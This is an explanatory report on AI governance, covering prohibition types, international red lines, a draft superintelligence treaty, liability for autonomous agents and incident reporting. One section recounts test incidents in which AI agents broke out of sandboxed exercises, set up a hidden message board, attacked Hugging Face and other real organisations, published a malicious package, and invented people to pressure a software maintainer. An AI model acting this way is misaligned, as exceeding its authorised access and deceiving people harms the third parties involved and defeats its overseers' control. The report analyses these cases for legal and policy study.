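| | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on deploying a model | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent |

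New York kept some requirements that go beyond California's. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* highlights a new state office, funded by fees on developers, that can issue regulations and publish an annual report on AI safety. The Senate's account of the law describes plans, assessments and reports, but no prohibition on deployment.

The deleted ban would have been hard to apply because developers would have had to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened and then decide whether that chance was unreasonable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the AI Act and SB 53 expect developers to assess such risks but largely leave the method undefined, and that experts have not agreed on the best one. The final RAISE Act has the same difficulty, since developers still need to identify catastrophic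 risks. But a bad estimate under a duty to publish leads to a poor report, whereas under the deleted ban it could have kept a safe model off the market or allowed a dangerous one to be released.

### Prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions

Outside the United States and China, rules that prohibit an outcome are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer. Five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills issued by 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents containing 127 prohibitions.

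They classified 90 of the 127 prohibitions as targeting uses, 24 as targeting capabilities and 13 as targeting outcomes, meaning harmful results "regardless of design or intent". About half of the use prohibitions were in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions came from the United Arab Emirates. None of the 127 prohibitions specified a capability threshold at which it would take effect.

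Regulators can enforce some rules on outcomes before harm occurs. Article 5(1)(a) covers harm that is reasonably likely, and the nudification ban lets regulators test a system for a reproducible result before any victim exists. Schwab and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they argue that regulators can test a capability before release but can enforce rules on uses and outcomes only after misconduct or harm. Their argument does hold for an outcome rule that does not mention likelihood or foreseeability.

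Of the survey's 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent specified no way to detect a breach. Among the rest, more than half relied on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and 30 per cent mentioned monitoring without saying who was responsible. Only 14 per cent, or about eight prohibitions, named an outside monitor. Absolute bans lacked a detection mechanism most often, in 27 of 39 cases. Many of these bans appear in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, or in ethics charters, which rely on public pressure.

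Authorities may look for breaches of a law even if it doesn't say how to detect them. The police investigate murders, for example, though murder statutes rarely explain how the police will discover one. But other people will notice that a murder victim is gone, while a person whom an AI system has manipulated may never realise it. If regulators rely on complaints to find that kind of harm, they will probably miss most breaches.

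The survey records what documents require, not whether anyone obeys or enforces them. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and they left out military and national security rules. Their total combines binding laws with voluntary guidance and unpassed bills. They also assigned each prohibition a single target, but a clause such as Article 5(1)(a) combines a technique, an effect and a harm, so the count of 13 outcome prohibitions depends partly on how they classified such clauses. Even if the true number were twice as high, outcome prohibitions would still be a small minority.

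National laws also give diplomats little to copy for the most dangerous uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on helping people acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Rules on loss of control were more common but varied widely. Emirati ethics principles oppose systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans, an assessment framework in New South Wales refers to kill switches and limits on self-replication, and Indian guidelines require human approval for critical actions.

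### Red lines from Beijing and the Global Call

An AI red line is a proposed limit that developers, users or systems must never cross. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on five red lines at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it at its launch. The call did not include a definitive list of red lines, but the campaign published examples.

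The table classifies the five Beijing limits and a selection of the campaign's examples, all in paraphrase.

| Proposed limit | Source | Closest type of ban |
|---|---|---|
| No system able to copy or improve itself without human approval | Beijing | Capability |
| No system that acts to increase its own power unduly | Beijing | Use, but by the system itself |
| No system that greatly increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Beijing | Capability, defined by its effect on users |
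| No system able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm | Beijing | Capability, defined by a harmful result |
| No system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about these dangers | Beijing | Capability |
| No delegation of nuclear launch decisions to AI | Global Call | Use |
| No AI for mass surveillance | Global Call | Use |
| No AI that poses as a human without disclosing it | Global Call | Use |
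| No system that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control | Global Call | Capability |

None of these limits is a pure effect-based ban. The Beijing limit on cyberattacks comes closest in its wording because it mentions losses, but a system would cross the line as soon as it could cause those losses. An evaluator would have to let the system attack a simulated network and then estimate what the same attack would cost a real company. The limit on weapons also refers to an effect, in this case on people's abilities. Testers can measure that effect before any weapon exists by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the system.

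The preference for capabilities makes sense for dangers that would be very hard to reverse. If a system has copied itself onto thousands of computers, a court order may come too late to help. But somebody has to agree on tests and thresholds, which Schwab and colleagues found that national legislators have not done. The Global Call asks for independent evaluation before deployment and for an international body that can audit developers.

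Governments do not appear to have reached the agreement the campaign wanted, and its deadline is less than a month away. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but neither can adopt a prohibition, because the panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which, according to Schwab and colleagues, does not mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The UN talks closest to producing prohibitions concern autonomous weapons.

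### Weapons with unpredictable effects

The ICRC has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban would restrict how an army uses a weapon as well as how the weapon is designed. Suppose an army has a drone that attacks anything emitting a certain radar signal. The proposal would permit the army to fly it for an hour over open sea, where the commander may know that only enemy warships carry that radar. It would prohibit a two-day flight over a coastal city, where the drone might strike a ferry or an airport and the commander cannot predict which.

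An army would break the ICRC's proposed ban by launching a weapon without knowing well enough what it would do, even if the weapon happened to hit only warships. Additional Protocol I, by contrast, does not hold an army responsible for environmental damage that nobody could have expected. The ICRC's approach suits machine learning better, since a developer may be unable to say what a system will do in unfamiliar surroundings. That uncertainty is the reason for the ICRC's ban, but it could protect the army under a test of foreseeable harm.

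Military planners can fairly object that no weapon is perfectly predictable and an artillery shell may also land in the wrong street. But gunners know roughly how far shells scatter, whereas the drone's errors depend on what it encounters. Compliance with the rule would still be hard for other states to verify, because the commander's knowledge comes from test results and intelligence that armies keep secret.

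On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the talks continue to require consensus, either country could block a ban on unpredictable weapons. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions faced the same obstacle in 2007 and wrote their treaty elsewhere, without the main military powers.

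## Intent and causation when an AI system does the harm

The ICRC's proposed rule on unpredictable weapons applies to a commander who decides to launch one. In July 2026, three organisations disclosed or discovered that AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves and choose their own steps, had attacked real computer systems during tests. Nobody had decided to attack those systems. A rule that requires hostile intent can fail in such a case, because the people in charge meant no harm and the software has no state of mind that a court knows how to examine.

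### Three sets of tests

All three organisations were measuring how well AI models can hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to solve hacking exercises inside sealed virtual computers. The agents found flaws in a shared server, used it as a message board and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their exercises. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Most of the agents already had the correct answers, but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading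 software to check their method too.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 continued its attack, while an unreleased research model stopped. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then concluded that it was in a simulation and published the package, which 15 real systems ran.

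The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent had received no instructions for or against deceiving anyone.

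None of these events would break a rule like ENMOD's, which requires a hostile purpose. Criminal law has a similar difficulty because it generally requires a culpable state of mind as well as a wrongful act, as Just Security explains. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company can be liable under that law for a break-in by an autonomous agent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that the law would probably cover the same acts by a human. The firm also warns that British law may not punish someone who negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do this.

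### Risky agents without intentions

Before these incidents, two Yale law professors had proposed a way round the problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). They point out that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, owners could gain immunity by using a program. They compare AI programs to agents in the older legal sense, people who act on someone else's behalf, except that the programs have no intentions and create risks.

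Courts already have two methods for cases where intentions are hidden or missing. They can ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who was substantially certain of injuring another person as having intended the injury. Or they can apply an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin want courts to use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law would otherwise require proof of recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

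The people or companies behind an AI program always bear responsibility for the harm it does. They can be liable for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it badly, or for offering it to others when a reasonable person would know it might do harm. A company cannot lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

Suppose a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician. To win a defamation suit under American law, the politician must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for a chatbot. Ayres and Balkin would instead examine whether the chatbot's designers took reasonable care over training data, filters and testing. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes would not excuse a careless design.

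Their main justification is that tests of actual intention exist to protect human freedom. People who fear punishment for honest mistakes say and do less, but a program has no such freedom to lose. For speech, a serious worry remains that the program's owner may become cautious and make it refuse to discuss politicians at all, which would leave the public with less information. This worry is a weak argument for leniency towards break-ins.

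*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that software does not become a legal agent merely by acting like one. This objection only slightly weakens Ayres and Balkin's conclusion, because they also rely on product defect law, which does not require the software to be an agent.

### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Other lawyers think that an AI system's conduct can itself count as intentional. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that intent has always been a tool for assigning responsibility, and that courts have never needed to know what anyone was actually thinking. Courts convict corporations of crimes even though corporations have no minds. A man who claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm still had to sell it, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Gervais and Nay therefore reject the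 view that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack minds, and they cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of that view.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for courts to weigh:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how opaque its workings are
- how risky the setting is, for example because the users are children

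In 50 trials testing the second factor, an agent's task failed repeatedly, and the agent did not drift from its goal in any of them. A system might meet the standard for a civil claim but not for a crime.

The first two factors describe purposeful behaviour, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack would score highly on both. Opacity and a risky setting are reasons to require a company to explain itself or take more care, but neither is evidence that a system was pursuing a goal. Ayres and Balkin's approach already allows these requirements.

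The two positions are similar in that both ascribe intentions to software for legal purposes and leave people and companies responsible, but they could produce different results. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, it would probably not be liable under a test of reasonable care. But a court that treated the agents' persistence as intentional conduct could still hold the company responsible, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does intentionally at work.

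California's SB 53 uses part of this idea in its definition of catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the definition covers, besides cyberattacks, unsupervised acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

Comparing the model with a human avoids debate about whether a model has a mind, but murder and theft both require a mental element, so someone still has to decide what the imaginary human knew. A person who sincerely believed that a company was fictional would not intend to steal its real passwords, so Mythos 5's upload might not be theft under this test. That defence would be much harder for a person who had described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Investigators can use a model's written reasoning much as they would use a suspect's notes, although it does not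 always reveal what produced the behaviour.

California has also restricted the defence that the AI acted alone. In its analysis of what appears to be AB 316, enacted in 2025, the California State Assembly says that removing this defence ensures "there is a legal entity held to account". Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

### Who could have expected the attacks

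If the test is what a competent person should have expected, as in Additional Protocol I's "may be expected", the answer depends on how precisely one describes the event. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that agents would exploit an unknown flaw in how Hugging Face handled one type of data file, but OpenAI had reason to expect that agents would leave their sealed computers and look for answers elsewhere.

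The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark whose authors included OpenAI researchers. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, their paper of 11 May reported that one model had captured 210 answers, 90 of them through a weakness other than the assigned one. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was and allowed the tests to resume. A court applying an objective standard would probably not excuse that ignorance, because the company already had the information.

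Anthropic has a better argument, since neither it nor the contractor that ran the tests knew that the internet connection was open. But Anthropic accepts that checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem. Under the ICRC's reading of the Protocol, what an army can foresee includes what a reasonable check would have found. If the same standard applied to Anthropic, its ignorance would be only a partial defence.

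AISI was the deployer because it decided how to run the models, though it did not develop them. It says it did not anticipate that agents would target real people. Its agents did so between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. By then a well-informed tester had some reason to expect attacks on outsiders, though OpenAI had not yet published the details and four days is little time to redesign a test. The invented identities were harder to foresee. AISI acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough.

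An ordinary user usually knows the least about what an agent might do. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet has no reason to expect it to break into a computer system, but a user who gives it passwords and tells it to get a competitor's prices by any means does have reason to expect that. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers control training, deployers control safeguards and access, integrators decide how a system fits into other software, and users decide how far to rely on it.

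### When a state is responsible

An AI treaty would also need a rule for when an AI system's act counts as the act of a state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, even when officials exceed their instructions. It is responsible for a private company's conduct in fewer cases, such as when the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopted the conduct as its own.

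AISI belongs to the British government, so its decision to run the tests is attributable to the United Kingdom. It is less settled whether each step an agent takes is also attributable to the state. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that lawyers should interpret the 2001 articles to make states responsible for the acts of the agents they deploy, without giving the agents legal personality. This seems right, because otherwise a government could escape responsibility by giving a task to software instead of an official. However, the argument does not address agents deployed by private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no sign that the US government directed the attacks by these companies' agents, so the attacks are probably not attributable to the United States.

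A state can still breach its own duty by failing to control private conduct. This duty of due diligence requires the state to make reasonable efforts to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

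Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and disables a hospital network in another country. The United States would not be responsible merely because the company is American. It might be responsible if officials knew the agent was loose, could have had it shut down or warned the hospital, and did nothing. Due diligence, like Article 55's duty of care, concerns conduct rather than results.

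Governments disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed it as a voluntary norm. The duty depends heavily on what officials know or ought to know. If companies don't have to report escaped agents, a government can often truthfully say it didn't know about them.

### Measuring what the AI contributed

A rule against a harmful result also requires proof that the AI helped to cause it. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem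 Post, 2026) that the tool was Binance's own, that hijacking it was the only new step, and that the other steps needed no AI.

A rule requiring hostile intent would work well here because the thieves' aim is obvious, but causation is harder to establish. Segal's point about how new the method was doesn't settle it, because the same theft can require both a familiar method and a new one. The tool was a cause of the whole loss if the thieves could not have reached the money without it, but it may have made little difference if they would have found another way in after months of preparation.

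Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds with the AI and *q* the chance that it succeeds without it. If the AI never makes an attack less likely to succeed, then the share of successful attacks that would have failed without it is (*p* − *q*) / *p*. If the tool raised the thieves' chance of success from 30 to 60 per cent, it would have been decisive in half of the successful thefts. If their chance without it was already 55 per cent, the share falls to about 8 per cent.

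Nobody has published such figures for Binance, and they would be hard to estimate. Jackson and colleagues find that existing methods for measuring cyber risk cannot trace how a particular AI ability makes an attack possible. They discuss networks of linked probabilities, which can represent an attack like the one on Binance by making each stage's chance of success depend on the stage before. But the probabilities come from experts, whose estimates are often poorly calibrated.

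For some kinds of help, an experiment can measure both chances directly. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

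That is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it does not rule out a smaller one. If the novices were split evenly and AI help doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, a trial of this size would more often than not fail to find a statistically significant difference. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. And a trial gives an average for a group, so it could not establish whether AI was decisive for a particular attacker.

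### Harms spread over many small events

The same arithmetic creates a problem when an AI system harms many people slightly or rarely. Suppose that 1,000 in every million people develop a certain illness in a year, and that 1,200 in every million otherwise similar users of a chatbot do. The chatbot has made 200 users per million ill, but the chance that it caused any particular user's illness is only one in six. If each patient sued separately and had to prove that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, they would all lose.

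*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which billions of agents make rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. An agent might, for example, move a small sum out of a bank that looks slightly weak. If millions of agents did so in the same minute, the result could be a bank run that nobody intended and no single agent caused.

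*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that have already occurred. In one, thousands of users acting independently used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The Grok images were clearly harmful, but the OpenAI figure is much weaker evidence of harm, because any group of hundreds of millions of people includes many who are unwell, and the figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse.

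For continuing harms like the second, Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which compare fraud losses with a normal level and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would agree on categories of harm, have companies measure them continuously, and then require a report when a rate rises abnormally. This would detect a new version of a chatbot that suddenly made more users ill, but not a harm that was already high when measurement began and stayed there. At first, most of the measurements would also come from the developers.

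### Incident reporting under SB 53 and the EU AI Act

Regulators can discover such patterns only if someone reports the events. SB 53 and the EU AI Act require some reports, mostly after harm has occurred. The table draws on the legal definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) and the account of who must report in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). A model's weights are the files that contain what it has learned.

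| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Harm to people | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health |
| Other harm | Damage from a catastrophic risk | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment |
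| Deadline | Usually 15 days | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Reports before harm | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No general duty |
| Small related incidents | No rule for adding them up | No working rule for adding them up |

The European list covers smaller harms, such as one person's death from any malfunction. SB 53 has the only clause in either law that clearly applies before anyone is hurt, but it is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that it covered the attack on Hugging Face. For the clause to apply, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, outside a test designed to elicit them, and in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's full account, published in August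 after their paper was written, describes a hidden message board that strengthens the case for deception. But the greater risk of catastrophe is still hard to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited damage.

AISI's worst case shows why near misses matter. Only a careful maintainer stopped the malicious code, and the next maintainer may be less careful. Aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report them. They also found no AI equivalent of the EU rule that requires banks and other financial firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together. SB 53 refers to "a single incident", so 10,000 small injuries from one fault might never reach its threshold.

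Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. The criteria treat some events, including loss of control and theft of weights, as urgent even before they cause harm, and group incidents that share a cause. They leave out intent because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours and do not need it to decide whether to respond. International health rules likewise require a country to report a case of smallpox whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. Ten incidents are too few to show that the criteria would work in general, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. But the argument for leaving out intent is convincing for reporting, because a false alarm does far less harm than a wrongful conviction.

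Incident counts are also hard to interpret. According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 55 per cent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* warns that such totals cannot show whether systems have become more harmful or only more widely used. If use of AI doubled in that year, the number of incidents per use fell. Totals also depend on what is counted as one incident. AISI's tests produced 19 actions in 10 runs and one declared security incident, while Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, whereas Anthropic found break-ins in about 0.004 per cent of the runs it reviewed. The gap is weak evidence of how careful either organisation was, because AISI's figure comes from a single hard exercise with open internet access,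 and Anthropic's from a search through many kinds of test.

### Which AI harms others could verify

The table applies the four conditions for verifying an effect to the kinds of harm discussed here.

| Harm | Distinct signal | Baseline | Traceable source | Body able to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company | Sometimes | Usually, in network records | Often only with the developer's records | National courts, if the law covers acts that nobody directed |
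| Thieves hijack an AI tool | Yes, the money is missing | Yes | Thieves perhaps, but the AI's share is disputed | National courts, with little power over a hostile state |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | Often none before an attack or arrest | Trials can supply one | Difficult without the user's conversations | National courts |
| A chatbot makes many users slightly more ill | No | Mostly missing | Possible for a group, rarely for one person | Regulators and courts, if they accept statistical evidence |

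Break-ins look the most promising, but outsiders would have struggled to verify even those of July 2026. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Hugging Face detected its intruder and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but OpenAI's own investigators made the link to the company's models, on 20 July. Foreign governments could collect debris from a nuclear test themselves, but the most useful evidence of what an AI agent did, and why, is usually on the computers of the company that ran it.

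## Effect bans compared with capability bans for advanced AI

Because developers hold much of the evidence about AI harms, governments may prefer to limit what developers can build. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to endanger human survival, turned this idea into a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Their draft shows what a capability-based ban would require of governments.

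### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft's legal definition is based on a possible effect: it covers any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so the draft would limit the computing power that parties could use for training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations.

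| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Giving an existing model further training with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
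| Research on more efficient training methods or AI chips | Banned or monitored |

The ban on training starts at one hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 first applies. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, and a technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

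Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so their proposed treaty would limit computing power instead. It would also avoid disputes about purpose by assuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to create superintelligence. An accuser would only have to show how large a training run was, rather than show a hostile use as ENMOD requires.

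Verification starts with the chips. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could hardly complete a banned training run. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to place them in declared facilities, where inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun computations to check the owners' declarations. New chips are fairly easy to track because one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Older chips are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues accept that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to locate.

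The research limits are harder to check because a few scientists with ordinary computers could make a forbidden discovery. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, and asylum for whistleblowers. A party could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve the inspection by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can protect itself under ENMOD. Their intelligence services would keep watching each other, so the veto would harm those two countries less than it would harm everyone else.

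A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets the same limits on training but has a 15-member council that decides by majority. Because no government could veto an inspection, the treaty would probably be less attractive to the two governments it needs most.

As a last resort, parties could sabotage, seize or bomb the computers of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, even if that state had not joined the treaty. Parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a state outside the treaty would not be bound by that agreement and would keep its rights under the UN Charter. If that state had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could start a catastrophic war.

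### Objections to the draft

A limit on computing power would not by itself stop AI from improving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips. The draft's research restrictions address this problem, but they are also its most intrusive rules.

Finke is mainly concerned with how such a treaty would end. None of the treaties in his survey, which range from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, sets criteria for ending it entirely. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as expert consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work, but leave the details open. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development can safely resume. He also prefers four months' notice of withdrawal to the draft's twelve, because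 a rival outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about that time. A shorter notice period would reassure cautious governments but give the remaining parties less time to respond to a government that left to race ahead.

The treaty also raises civil liberties concerns, because it would have governments track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be a far greater threat to freedom. That reply is strong only if one expects superintelligence soon.

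The draft also depends on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence just by being used. Models have improved a great deal since. The draft's reasoning implies that once a model can substantially automate AI research, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training, and use is much harder to monitor.

The commentator Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, doubts that international rules can bind a US government that sees sovereignty over AI development as a strategic necessity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for their proposed treaty today. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and hope that leaders who come to fear human extinction will accept the rest of the treaty.

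### Researchers' doubts about measurable red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it.

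One doubt was about how to define a red line, because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger, as one participant said. A regulator can easily check whether a model scores above 80 per cent on a programming test, but a harmless model might score above that and a dangerous one below it. "Self-improvement" describes the danger better, but it could also cover ordinary software that makes other software run faster.

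Participants also doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian levels of control. Timing was another problem, because a red line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, for example through mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

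The interviews are weak evidence of how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted worked for companies that a red line would restrict. The doubt about definition is still convincing, because the draft treaty has this problem. Its limit of 10^24 operations is easy to state but only loosely related to whether a model could destroy humanity.

### The case for banning effects

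Deaths and financial losses are easier to define than capabilities. Jackson and colleagues explain that benchmarks, the standard tasks that developers use to test models, can mix several abilities and stop being informative once most models score near the top. Developers can also game them. A rule against killing more than 50 people avoids these problems.

Supporters of capability bans can answer that effects are hard to define too. Lawyers still disagree about ENMOD after almost 50 years, and there is no agreed measure of how much manipulation is too much. But the definition of death does not need to change when a company releases a new model. The argument that effects are easier to define than capabilities is therefore strong for physical and financial harm, but weak for harm to people's judgement.

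Fixed limits on computing power also become less effective as training requires less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 a little over four years from now. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. A single discovery can also have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

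The draft treaty would let its director-general lower the limits immediately for 30 days, and the council could then make the change permanent. But as the limits fell, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable. An effect-based ban would not need such revisions, but cheap training would still weaken it, because dangerous models would end up with people who cannot be traced and could never pay for the damage.

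The third argument is that an effect-based ban lets states keep beneficial uses. A hospital and a criminal may use the same model, but the ban would restrict only the criminal. The draft treaty, by contrast, would stop most progress in general-purpose AI, potentially for decades.

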